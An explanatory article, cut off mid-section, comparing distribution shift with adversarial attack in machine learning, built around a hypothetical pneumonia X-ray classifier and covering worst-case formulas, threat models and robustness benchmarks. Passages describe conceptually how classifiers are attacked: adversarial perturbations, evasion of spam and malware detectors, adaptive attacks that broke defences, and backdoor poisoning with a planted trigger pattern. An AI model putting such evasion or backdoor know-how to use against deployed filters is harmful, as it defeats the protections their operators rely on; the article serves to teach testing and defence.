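# Distribution shift and adversarial attack: the two kinds of robustness in machine learning

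## How a trained model's assumptions fail, by accident and by attack

Robustness, in machine learning, is a trained system's ability to keep working when conditions differ from those its developers prepared it for. Researchers, standards bodies and lawmakers divide the subject by cause. Non-adversarial robustness, or natural robustness, concerns changes not intended to cause failure, such as a new camera or electrical noise in a sensor. Adversarial robustness concerns deliberate manipulation of the system's inputs, its training data or the model itself. Many failures of both kinds arise because ordinary training and testing assume that the data a system receives in use will come from the same distribution as its training data, which often does not hold outside the laboratory.

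### One distribution for training and testing

A hypothetical classifier labels chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Its developers collect past X-rays and label each with the correct answer. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, to lower the loss, a score that is high when an answer is wrong and low when it is right. The developers hold back some of the labelled X-rays from training, and the test result is how often the finished model is right on them.

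The result is evidence about next year's patients only if the X-rays in the training set, the test set and the clinic are all independent draws from a single distribution, P. Statisticians call this the "i.i.d." assumption, for independent and identically distributed. A distribution is like a list of every image-and-label pair that could turn up, with the frequency of each. Nobody has all of P, so developers can't compute the expected risk, which is the average loss over P. They instead minimise the empirical risk, which is the average loss on their training samples. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*). Developers hold back the test X-rays to reveal it.

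Under the assumption, a test result has a known margin of error. If the hypothetical classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, the standard error is about one percentage point, and its accuracy over P is very probably between 88 and 92 per cent. That margin accounts only for chance in the selection of test images. If the clinic's patients stop resembling P, the interval stays just as narrow, but it no longer describes the classifier's accuracy on those patients.

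### When the distribution changes

Call the input x and the correct label y. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in their joint distribution, the frequency with which each x and y occur together. That joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

The bar means "given", so P(y|x) is the probability of each label given a particular input. The usual types of shift differ in which factor changes.

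Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, the X-ray classifier moves to a clinic with older patients, but any given image is as likely as before to mean pneumonia. Under label shift, or prior probability shift, the frequency of each label, P(y), changes while P(x|y) stays the same. This happens when a winter epidemic triples the number of pneumonia cases but pneumonia looks the same on film. Under concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a new loan policy or a sudden change in the economy, after which the same applicant profile can point to a different outcome. Some authors use "concept shift" for every kind of dataset shift.

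A shift can do harm without changing a model's overall accuracy. Suppose the invented classifier catches 90 per cent of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy patients. When 5 per cent of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, it raises 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so about a third of its alarms are right. When the epidemic raises the share to 15 per cent, it produces 135 true alarms and 85 false ones, so about three fifths are right. Accuracy is 90 per cent in both cases, but a doctor who had learned to discount the alarms would now discount them too much. If the new frequency of pneumonia is known, the model's probabilities can be corrected with Bayes' theorem, as *Shift Happens* explains. This correction doesn't work for concept shift, because the relation between inputs and labels has changed in an unknown way.

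Telling covariate shift from label shift requires knowing how the data arise. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. In credit scoring, the customer's behaviour determines the label, so covariate shift is the more natural assumption. When the new data have no labels, the data alone cannot show which type of shift has occurred, as *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) points out. Real shifts need not fit either type. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) notes that researchers have given these two considerable attention because a fixed conditional distribution makes them relatively easy to treat mathematically.

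Whatever the type, the quantity a tester wants is the expected loss under the new distribution, Q:

E_Q[loss(f(x), y)]

Here f is the trained model, f(x) is its answer to input x, and y is the correct answer. The loss measures how far f(x) is from y, and E_Q is the average over pairs (x, y) drawn from Q. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the whole expression is the error rate in the new setting.

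The difficulty is knowing Q. Gojić, Vincan and colleagues (2023), in *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision*, stress how hard it is to predict which shifts will occur. They count it as distribution shift when a traffic-sign classifier trained on images from a region where it rarely snows encounters a sign in heavy snow. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, would not, because they treat snow in Florida as a rare draw from an unchanged distribution. For them, a shift requires a real change in the distribution, such as a move to a country with different signs. The distinction is useful for stating assumptions, but it matters less for the classifier's accuracy in the snow, since the training set contains few such images or none in either case. Distribution shift in the broad sense, a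 difference between the data a model trained on and the data it encounters, includes both cases.

The independence assumption can also fail. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) mention film recommenders, whose suggestions change what people like and therefore the data the recommenders receive next.

### When someone chooses the input

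An attacker searches for an input that makes the model fail, rather than drawing one from a distribution. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that an imperceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the alterations as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

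A test defines a "small" change by setting a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make. The budget depends on the norm, which is the way of measuring the size of a change. One common norm takes the largest change to any single pixel, another takes the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and a third counts the pixels that differ. For the invented X-ray classifier, a budget of two grey levels under the largest-change norm would let the attacker brighten or darken every pixel by up to two levels out of 256.

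With a budget in place the target quantity is the expected worst-case loss, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both attack and defence:

E_P[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x+δ), y)]

The letter δ (delta) is the change added to the input, and ‖δ‖ is its size. For each input, "max" gives the highest loss that any permitted change can cause. E_P averages these losses over inputs drawn from the original distribution P. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expression equals the share of inputs on which some permitted change produces an error. The model's robust accuracy is one minus that share.

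The expressions for shift and attack both reduce to the quantity that an ordinary test estimates when Q equals P in the first and ε is zero in the second. Under shift, inputs are still drawn at random but from a different population, whereas in an attack an opponent has altered every item in the original population.

A deliberate search can find errors that testing with random noise misses, as Szegedy and colleagues showed in an experiment on handwritten digits. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in one small network, but adversarial changes to the same images, with an average distortion of 0.058, made it misclassify every one. Even when the researchers added noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, about half were still classified correctly.

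The maximum in the worst-case formula is also unknown. Mądry and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain a given attack has found the most damaging change, so a failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

Besides a budget, a test has to state a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) distinguishes attackers who want to get one particular file past the system from those who want to make the system useless for everybody. It also distinguishes attackers who know the model's parameters from those who can only send it queries and read the answers. What an attacker can change depends on the application. A spammer can change only so many words before the message loses its meaning, and someone hiding malicious code in a PDF may be able to add content to the file but not remove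 any.

In data poisoning, attackers act earlier, inserting or modifying training samples to change how the finished model behaves. Neither formula covers this directly, because poisoning changes the trained model f, while both formulas take f as given and describe changes in its inputs.

### Cause and place

Nolte and colleagues observe that unintended outputs can come from adversarial or non-adversarial factors, and that either kind can affect the training data, the input or the model, which gives six combinations.

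| | Training data | Input | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Wrong labels slip into the training set | A new X-ray machine changes the look of the images | A miscalculation leaves some parameters inaccurate |
| Intent | An attacker inserts misleading samples | Someone puts stickers on a road sign so that a classifier misreads it | A supplier hides a trojan in the model |

The X-ray machine is an example from Nolte and colleagues. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) report in *A.I. Robustness* that a general definition of robustness in the literature is insensitivity to inaccurate parameters. The attacks in the lower row all appear in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST. Its glossary defines a trojan as a hidden modification that seems harmless until a signal from the attacker activates it.

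The row gives the kind of robustness at stake, and the column shows where to look for the fault. The EU AI Act also divides by intent, but it calls the two sides robustness and cybersecurity. An attack can fall in more than one cell. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker must control both the training data and the input, because they plant a pattern in the data, such as a small white square, and later add it to an input to trigger the error. Attacks that only extract private information from a model fall outside the grid because they need not make it answer wrongly.

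### Two literatures and their names

Research on accidental failure began in statistics. In 1964, Peter Huber gave a mathematical basis to robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when a small part of the data does not follow the assumed distribution. Shimodaira introduced covariate shift in 2000, and Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues later added the umbrella term "dataset shift".

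Biggio and Roli trace the other line of research, adversarial machine learning, to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get an email past a linear spam filter while keeping it readable. Kearns and Li had published earlier theoretical work on malicious errors in 1988. Vassilev and colleagues list that work under evasion, the manipulation of inputs to a trained model, but *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) counts it as poisoning, which fits better because the errors are in the training data.

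Two groups then independently developed much the same method in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, who worked in computer security, presented theirs in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (cited here as 2017, but dating from 2013). They pointed out that classical learning assumes a stationary distribution, while a spammer or malware writer actively changes it. Their attack on PDF malware detectors repeatedly computes and makes the small change that lowers the malware score fastest, while staying within a maximum distance from the original file. That maximum distance is effectively a perturbation budget. Szegedy and colleagues, who were studying what neural networks learn, instead chose the wrong answer they wanted and looked for the smallest change that produced it. Their paper drew so much attention that many later authors mistook it for the start of the field, an error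 that Biggio and Roli correct at some length.

The two traditions are less distinct in their mathematics than in their history. Mądry and colleagues trace their worst-case formula back to the statistician Abraham Wald, and *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) applies the same minimise-the-maximum idea to whole distributions, including accidental shifts. A study that uses such a formula is therefore not necessarily about attackers.

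The current names for the two kinds of robustness seem to have arisen because "robustness" had come to mean mostly the adversarial kind. Drenkow and colleagues searched the computer-vision literature from 2012 to mid-2021 without using adversarial terms, yet purely adversarial studies made up nearly half of those they had to exclude. They found formal definitions of robustness largely absent from the 53 studies they kept, and called their subject "non-adversarial robustness". Vassilev and colleagues cover the adversarial side and exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary. Tocchetti and colleagues, who summarised 380 papers, named the two branches adversarial and natural. Gojić and colleagues treat "natural" and "non-adversarial" as synonyms, and *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) describes the pair as the common way to organise the literature.

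*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) accepts that an attacker can also induce a distribution shift, whereas the narrower usage reserves the term for differences that nobody chose in order to make a model fail. The narrower usage is more practical for a tester because it separates attacks from other causes of failure. "Non-adversarial" is also a more exact label for these other causes than "natural", because they include artificial changes such as image compression and noise that researchers add by computer.

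## Deciding which kind of failure to test for

A tester told only to check that a classifier is "robust" cannot know whether to collect X-rays from another hospital or to search for alterations that fool the model. The choice depends on what somebody intends to claim about the system, so the tester needs to know the claim before choosing a test.

### Writing the claim

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness claim by four parts: the system, the behaviour it must keep up, the condition under which it must do so, and the result that counts as a pass (the acceptance criterion). In the paper's example, an image classifier must keep a minimum accuracy when the test images contain random noise of a stated severity. A pass is evidence about that noise only, so blur and fog need separate claims.

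Freiesleben and Grote (2023) use a similar scheme in *Beyond generalization*. They call the thing that must stay stable the target, the thing that changes the modifier, the range of changes the domain, and the permitted loss of stability the tolerance. Their tolerance limits how far the target may move from its starting value, whereas an acceptance criterion usually sets a minimum value. If the minimum is 85 per cent, a model that drops from 95 to 86 per cent on a new scanner passes, and so does one that drops from 87 to 86 per cent, although the first has lost far more. A hospital deciding whether to use a model mostly needs to know whether it meets the minimum, while a developer looking for the cause of a failure mostly needs to know how far performance dropped.

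The developers of the invented X-ray classifier trained it on X-rays from three hospitals. A fourth hospital, which has just bought a new scanner, wants to use it. The developers write one claim about the scanner and one about deliberate manipulation, with a budget ε of two grey levels out of 256.

| Part | Claim about shift | Claim about attack |
|---|---|---|
| System | The trained X-ray classifier | The same classifier |
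| Required behaviour | The correct label, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" | The correct label, despite the alteration |
| Condition | X-rays of the fourth hospital's patients, taken on the new scanner | Held-out X-rays from the three training hospitals, altered by someone who knows the model's parameters and may change every pixel by up to ε |
| Acceptance criterion | At least 85% accuracy | At least 50% robust accuracy |

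Half the X-rays in each test set show pneumonia, so that a program cannot score highly by always giving the same answer. At a hospital where 5 per cent of patients have the disease, a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be 95 per cent accurate. Its robust accuracy would also be 95 per cent, because no alteration to an X-ray changes its answer. On the balanced test sets, its ordinary and robust accuracy are both 50 per cent, so it fails the shift claim but still just passes the attack claim. Robust accuracy therefore means little unless it is reported with the same model's ordinary accuracy. *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2021) explicitly treats robustness as separate from accuracy, and counts a classifier that always gives the same answer as maximally robust.

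An attack on the fourth hospital's own X-rays would combine the two conditions, and neither claim covers it.

### Three questions about the condition

How to test the condition depends on who or what selects it, whether it would change in response to a defence, and whether anyone can estimate how often it will occur.

A condition is adversarial when someone selects it for the errors it causes. A person who alters an X-ray to attack a classifier picks the alteration because the classifier gets it wrong. A hospital's buyers also choose a new scanner, but they choose it for its price or image quality, without regard to its effect on the classifier, so the change in the images is a distribution shift.

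How to test a classifier depends on whether the condition it faces responds to a defence. If the developers retrain it on images from a new scanner, the scanner keeps producing the same sort of image, so a fresh sample shows how much the retraining helped. If they retrain it on X-rays that an attacker altered last month, the attacker can search the retrained model for new errors. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain this difference in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* by who moves first. A procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, even if a malicious person runs it, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. If the procedure depends on the model's parameters, there is no fixed distribution to sample. Carlini and Wagner, for example, broke many of the detectors that several research groups had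 built to recognise adversarial examples by their statistics. A random sample is therefore enough for a condition that doesn't respond, but a condition that does respond needs an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

How much a test result matters depends on how often that kind of failure will occur. Every X-ray at the fourth hospital will come from the new scanner, but no record shows how many will come from an attacker. That share matters because defences often reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose the undefended classifier is right on 90 per cent of ordinary X-rays and 5 per cent of attacked ones, and a defended version is right on 84 and 50 per cent. The defence loses 6 points on ordinary images and gains 45 on attacked ones, so it reduces total errors only if attackers supply more than 6/(6 + 45), or about 12 per cent, of the images. Gilmer and colleagues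 reproduce a real comparison of this kind, in which one defence was worth having only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. This calculation treats every error as equally serious. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, adds that in security it also matters how easily an attacker can find an error and repeat it.

None of these answers depends on how large a change is or how it looks. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet it counts as a large change under the usual norms. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing make enormous changes to the picture, cropping it or re-filming a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers put up with it. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, gives an example of two identical X-ray images with different histories. One comes from a patient with Covid-19. The other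 is in the records of a healthy patient, but someone has hacked the hospital's records and made that patient's X-ray look exactly like the first.

### An attack as a worst-case shift

The two kinds of robustness are mathematically related. Under one measure of the distance between distributions, the expected worst-case loss under attack equals the loss under the worst distribution shift of a given size.

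The measure is the Wasserstein-∞ distance, written W∞. Picture the distribution P as sand spread over all possible X-rays, deeper where an X-ray is more common. Turning P into another distribution Q means carrying sand from place to place. Every plan for doing so has a longest carry, and W∞(P, Q) is the longest carry under the plan that makes it as short as possible. So W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε means, as Pydi and Jog explain in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022), that all the probability in P can move to Q without any of it moving more than ε. Labels have to stay where they are. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, ensure this by making the distance between two examples infinite if their labels differ. The identity is then:

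max over W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε of E_Q[loss(f(x), y)] = E_P[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x+δ), y)]

On the left, an opponent picks one distribution Q near P, and the loss is the average over Q. On the right, the opponent alters each input separately within the budget.

The left side cannot be larger than the right. For any Q within ε of P, some plan turns P into Q by moving each input x to an input x′ at most ε away, with the same label y. The loss at x′ is then no higher than the maximum loss within ε of x. Averaging over all inputs shows that the loss under Q is no higher than the right side.

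The left side cannot be smaller than the right. Let Q\* be the distribution we get by moving each x to the point within ε where the loss is highest. No point moves more than ε, so the opponent on the left side may choose Q\*, and the average loss under Q\* equals the right side.

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, prove the identity for classification error. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves it for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) uses it to connect adversarial training with optimisation over sets of distributions. Pydi and Jog show that some definitions of worst-case loss break down on sufficiently irregular sets of inputs, but a tester can ignore this problem because a test set is finite.

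Suppose the invented classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test X-rays right, but for 400 of those 900, some change of up to two grey levels would make it fail. Its robust accuracy is then 50 per cent. Replacing those 400 X-rays with their altered versions gives a new test set, Q\*, on which the classifier's ordinary accuracy is also 50 per cent. No other changes of up to two grey levels would give a test set with lower accuracy, because the classifier gets the other 500 X-rays right under every permitted change.

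Mathematically, an attack is therefore a shift to the worst distribution the attacker can reach. It differs from other shifts in how the distribution is selected. Q\* depends on the model f, so a retrained classifier with different weak points has a different Q\*, while the new scanner produces the same images whichever classifier is used.

Despite the identity, robust accuracy measures robustness to only some shifts. If the new scanner raises the average brightness of X-rays by 20 grey levels, changes of at most two levels cannot produce its images. If an epidemic triples the share of pneumonia cases, the distance between the old and new distributions is infinite, because the moves cannot change labels. Other Wasserstein distances average the moves instead of taking the longest, so an opponent can leave nine images in ten unchanged and change the tenth by 20 levels. *Adversarial Risk Bounds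 via Function Transformation* shows that robustness to every distribution within a given average distance is a stricter requirement than robustness when the same limit applies to each move.

A larger set is not necessarily more realistic, however. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) warn in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* that worst-case sets can include shifts that never happen, and that training against them makes models too cautious. They have an expert specify which variables could plausibly change, such as patients' ages when a model moves from a city hospital to a rural one, and then limit the size of the change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) keeps the adversary in the formula but restricts it to natural variation in the data. This restricted search is a reasonable test for conditions that nobody causes deliberately and whose frequency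 nobody can estimate.

### Disputed cases

A feedback loop arises when a model's outputs change the data it later receives. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a hospital that uses a Covid-19 model to decide whom to treat first. High-risk patients and people who distrust algorithms may start to avoid the hospital, leaving the model with a population it never trained on. These patients are responding to the model, as an attacker would, but they aren't choosing inputs to cause errors, so the failure is non-adversarial. The EU AI Act likewise deals with feedback loops under robustness rather than cybersecurity. Data from before deployment cannot show how often a condition created by deployment will occur, so the tester has to sample again after deployment and after each retraining.

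Applicants who adapt to a scoring rule are harder to classify. Some people, for instance, make small financial transactions to raise their credit score. Freiesleben and Grote class this as a shift that the model itself induces, separate from the adversarial kind. But they also suggest asking, among other questions, whether the environment adapts strategically to the model at the expense of its performance, and they call environments that do so adversarial. By that test, an applicant who games the score counts as adversarial.

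A better dividing line is whether the applicant changes the correct label along with the input. Paying off debts makes an applicant a better risk, so both change and the model may well stay right. An applicant who shuffles money between accounts to get an approval they haven't earned changes only the input, and will try something else if the lender stops counting those transactions. This is manipulation, even though the applicant wants a loan and doesn't care about the model's error rate. A sensible budget for testing it is the time and money the change would take the applicant, which a norm on the input does not measure.

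Classifiers get some unaltered photographs wrong. This is an ordinary error if the photograph turns up by chance, but an attack if someone looks for it and submits it on purpose. Gilmer and colleagues describe the simplest version as the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until one fails. They found people on Twitter fooling Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, with things like a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Because this attack doesn't require altering the input, a defence that raises robust accuracy but lowers ordinary accuracy makes it easier.

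Researchers build some test sets from images that a model has misclassified. By choosing these images, they decide what share of the set is hard, so the model's accuracy on it doesn't estimate its accuracy in use.

Graffiti on a stop sign is non-adversarial if the vandal painted it for passers-by rather than for the cameras in cars. A city can count such signs, and vandals won't change their style when a carmaker updates its software. The same paint is adversarial if someone designed the pattern to fool a classifier. Knocking the sign over to cause a crash falls between the two. Gilmer and colleagues consider this much easier than designing a subtle alteration, and certain to work. The intent is hostile, but a fallen sign looks the same whichever model the car uses, and wind can also knock signs down. The right test is therefore a sample of intersections with fallen or missing signs, and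 the attacker matters only when estimating how common they are.

A tired radiologist and an attacker can each mislabel the same X-ray, and the training data may not show whether the wrong label was a mistake or an attack. The number of wrong labels does not show this either. The radiologist's mistakes tend to fall on images that are hard to read, and a second reading of a random sample shows how common they are. An attacker picks the images whose wrong labels do the most damage, so a few may be enough, and a random sample may miss them all.

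The Wasserstein identity also applies when attackers alter the training images but not the labels. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) relies on the symmetry of the Wasserstein distance. If the poisoned data lie within ε of the clean distribution, the clean distribution lies within ε of the poisoned data. The worst-case loss within ε of the poisoned data is therefore an upper bound on the clean loss. Adversarial training lowers that bound, whether a person or a faulty scanner altered the images. The argument fails if the alterations exceed ε or if the attacker also changes labels.

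### Whether the division is real

Researchers disagree about how fundamental the division is. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists adversarial shift as one of three kinds of distribution shift, alongside shifts between subgroups and shifts to unseen data. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) puts distribution shift under robustness and adversarial attacks under privacy.

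The Wasserstein identity supports Adhikarla and colleagues on the mathematics, but their classification is less useful to a tester. A tester who treats an attack as one more shift will naturally collect a sample of attacked inputs and report the model's accuracy on it, but that figure is out of date as soon as the attacker adapts.

Tibo and colleagues show that a single framework can measure the two kinds of robustness separately. For each input, they measure the share of possible perturbations that leave the model's answer unchanged. The measure of safety against attack counts an input only if that share is 100 per cent, while the measure of accuracy under shift averages the shares across inputs. If 99 per cent of the perturbations leave an X-ray's label unchanged, the X-ray scores 0 on the measure for attacks and 0.99 on the measure for shift.

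Gilmer and colleagues accept that attacks are a separate problem but argue that research on them has mostly lacked realistic attackers. In the standard set-up, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. But spammers and malware writers can build any input from scratch, as long as it still delivers the advertisement or does the damage. In 2018 they looked for a real product whose attackers would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example.

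They also showed that a defence can pass the standard test and still be easy to fool. The best defence of the time for handwritten digits, by Mądry and colleagues, had withstood many attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. Its accuracy fell to zero when the attacker could repaint the background, as long as the digit stayed legible. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle fooled it after a median of six tries.

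Requiring a realistic attacker works well for the road sign and the credit applicant, where the threat depends on what the person wants and what it takes to get it. It doesn't help with feedback loops, which have no attacker.

Vandenburgh goes further and argues that only attacks likely to occur in deployment matter for safety. In the theory of knowledge, a belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong. A driver looking at a real barn does not know that it is a barn if the district is full of painted barn fronts, but can know it if the painted fronts are all in some other district. Similarly, a doctor can learn something from a classifier's answer even if an expert could fool the classifier, so long as nobody is likely to try. On this view, the importance of both attacks and shifts depends on how likely they are to occur, and keeping attackers away from the inputs can be as good as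 making the model resist them.

This works for graffiti and fallen signs, which people can count, but it works badly for the credit applicant, because the number of people who use a trick before it becomes known doesn't predict how many will use it afterwards. Vandenburgh partly addresses this by asking for stronger resistance where nobody can secure the inputs and adversaries are likely to be sophisticated, as on social media. The argument is also about whether users can know that an answer is right, and it leaves out how much harm a wrong answer does. A rare attack on a car may be worth testing for because of the harm alone.

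Both views challenge the attack claim for the invented X-ray classifier. An intruder who can alter stored X-rays by two grey levels can presumably also swap one patient's X-ray for another's. The swap would deceive the radiologist as well as the classifier, and no level of robust accuracy would prevent it. The hospital needs to know who would gain from a false diagnosis and whether access controls on the image archive would stop them. For security purposes, the 50 per cent claim is worth testing only if, despite those controls, some attacker could alter the images but not replace them.

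## Measuring performance under distribution shift

For the shift claim to hold, the invented X-ray classifier must be at least 85 per cent accurate on the fourth hospital's patients, who are X-rayed on the hospital's new scanner. To test this, the developers list the shifts that are plausible in the classifier's intended use, collect or simulate data for each one, measure accuracy overall and by subgroup, and compare the results with a baseline. They keep measuring after release because the hospital will keep changing.

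### Listing the shifts

For the X-ray classifier, the list would start with the scanner and go on to older or sicker patients, a pneumonia epidemic, and patients too ill to stand, whom radiographers have to X-ray in bed. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, offer a way to sort such a list. They treat the data as a mixture of domains, where a domain is a source with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a camera or a region:

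P = Σ q_d · P_d

Here P_d is the distribution of data from domain d, q_d is that domain's share of the total, and the sum runs over all domains. In domain generalisation, the system is applied to domains that were absent from its training data, such as the fourth hospital. In subpopulation shift, every domain was present in training but the shares change, as when a hospital that mostly treated young adults starts to treat mostly elderly people. Koh and colleagues typically score domain generalisation by average performance on the new domains, and subpopulation shift by performance on the domain where the system does worst, because that domain's share may grow.

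Any list of possible shifts will be incomplete. Gojić and colleagues point out that the cause of a shift is often hard to identify even after it has lowered a model's accuracy. One of their examples concerns ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to train and compare image classifiers. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced a second test set, ImageNet-V2, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Classifiers did markedly worse on it, although people do about equally well on both sets. A list of weather, lighting and camera changes would not have included this shift. Images from the place where a model will be used can reveal the effect of causes that nobody thought of, so they are more useful than simulated ones when developers can get them.

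### Simulating a shift

Developers who cannot get images from a shifted distribution can alter the ones they have. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (including changes in brightness) and digital faults such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every image.

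Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often obscures an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network:

CE_c = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c)

E(s, c) is the share of images that the model misclassifies under corruption c at severity s, and both sums run over the five severities. If a model has an average error rate of 60 per cent in fog and AlexNet's is 80 per cent, the model's corruption error for fog is 75 per cent. The model's overall score is the mean of its 15 corruption errors, and lower is better.

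ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7 per cent, but it also made fewer errors on clean images, 23.9 per cent against AlexNet's 43.5. To isolate the damage done by corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error from its error under corruption before dividing. They found negligible change from AlexNet to ResNet by this measure.

ImageNet-C gives its 15 types of corruption equal weight, however common each is in practice. A hospital's testers could leave out fog and snow and instead simulate underexposure, sensor noise or the blur from a patient's breathing, raising the severity until accuracy falls below 85 per cent. They should keep the simulated faults out of the training data, because a model trained on them can score well on the test and still fail on a new kind of fault. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask the same of anyone who uses their benchmark, and cite earlier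 work in which training on one kind of blur was not enough for a model to handle others.

### Collecting real data

WILDS, the benchmark by Koh and colleagues, consists of ten datasets with shifts from real applications. One of them, Camelyon17, has about 456,000 images of tissue from five hospitals. A model learns to recognise tumours in images from some of the hospitals and is then tested on images from another. A second dataset is for classifying land use in satellite images, with earlier years for training and later years for testing. In one example from this dataset, accuracy was 55.3 per cent in the Americas and 32.8 per cent in Africa, a difference that a worldwide average would hide.

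On all ten datasets, models trained with standard methods performed substantially worse under shift, and existing methods for dealing with shift did not remove the gap. Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large drops, so these results cannot show how harmful shifts usually are. They left out datasets in which the shift did little damage, such as street scenes from different locations and Yelp reviews by different users.

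In the invented example, the classifier is right on 94 per cent of the original test images. The developers then collect 1,000 labelled X-rays from the fourth hospital's scanner, half of them showing pneumonia. The classifier gets 880 right, so its accuracy is 88 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 86 to 90. The whole interval is above the 85 per cent minimum, so the claim passes.

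Accuracy can differ by subgroup. Suppose 100 of the X-rays show bedridden patients, and the classifier gets 70 of those right and 810 of the other 900. Its accuracy for the bedridden patients is 70 per cent, with an interval of about 61 to 79, well below the minimum. A missed pneumonia may be most dangerous for these patients. The developers would need about 2,000 such images to narrow that interval to two points either way, so they have to choose the subgroups before they collect the data.

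### Comparing with a baseline

The classifier lost six points on the new scanner. Whether that is a good result depends on how much other models lose. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80 to 75 per cent and another that falls from 90 to 76. The second is still more accurate under shift, but only because it started higher. To separate the two effects, they define effective robustness as the accuracy under shift minus the accuracy that a baseline predicts:

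ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the expected shifted accuracy for a model with a given ordinary accuracy. To find β, the tester runs a group of models with no special robustness measures on both sets and fits a line through the results. Taori and colleagues fit the line to the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, because straight lines work poorly for percentages, which cannot go above 100.

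Suppose the X-ray developers do this with 20 ordinary models trained on the same three hospitals' images. On the log-odds scale, their line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.94. It predicts 86 per cent accuracy on the new scanner for a model with 94 per cent ordinary accuracy, and 78 per cent for a model with 90 per cent. The classifier's 88 per cent is above the line's prediction of 86 per cent, so its effective robustness is 2 percentage points.

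The classifier's 2-point advantage over the baseline is weak evidence of unusual robustness. The interval for its accuracy runs from 86 to 90, so its effective robustness could be from 0 to 4 points even if the baseline were exact. A developer should test more images before crediting the 2 points to a new training method.

A training method can also raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both test sets, as adversarial training did on some video frames. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is accuracy under shift with the method minus accuracy under shift without it. A useful method improves both effective and relative robustness.

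### From simulated to natural shifts

Taori and colleagues used effective robustness to test whether simulated shifts are a good substitute for real ones. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, including image corruptions, small adversarial changes, and seven natural shifts of unaltered images. The models included 78 standard ones, which set the baseline, and 86 that developers had tried to make more robust.

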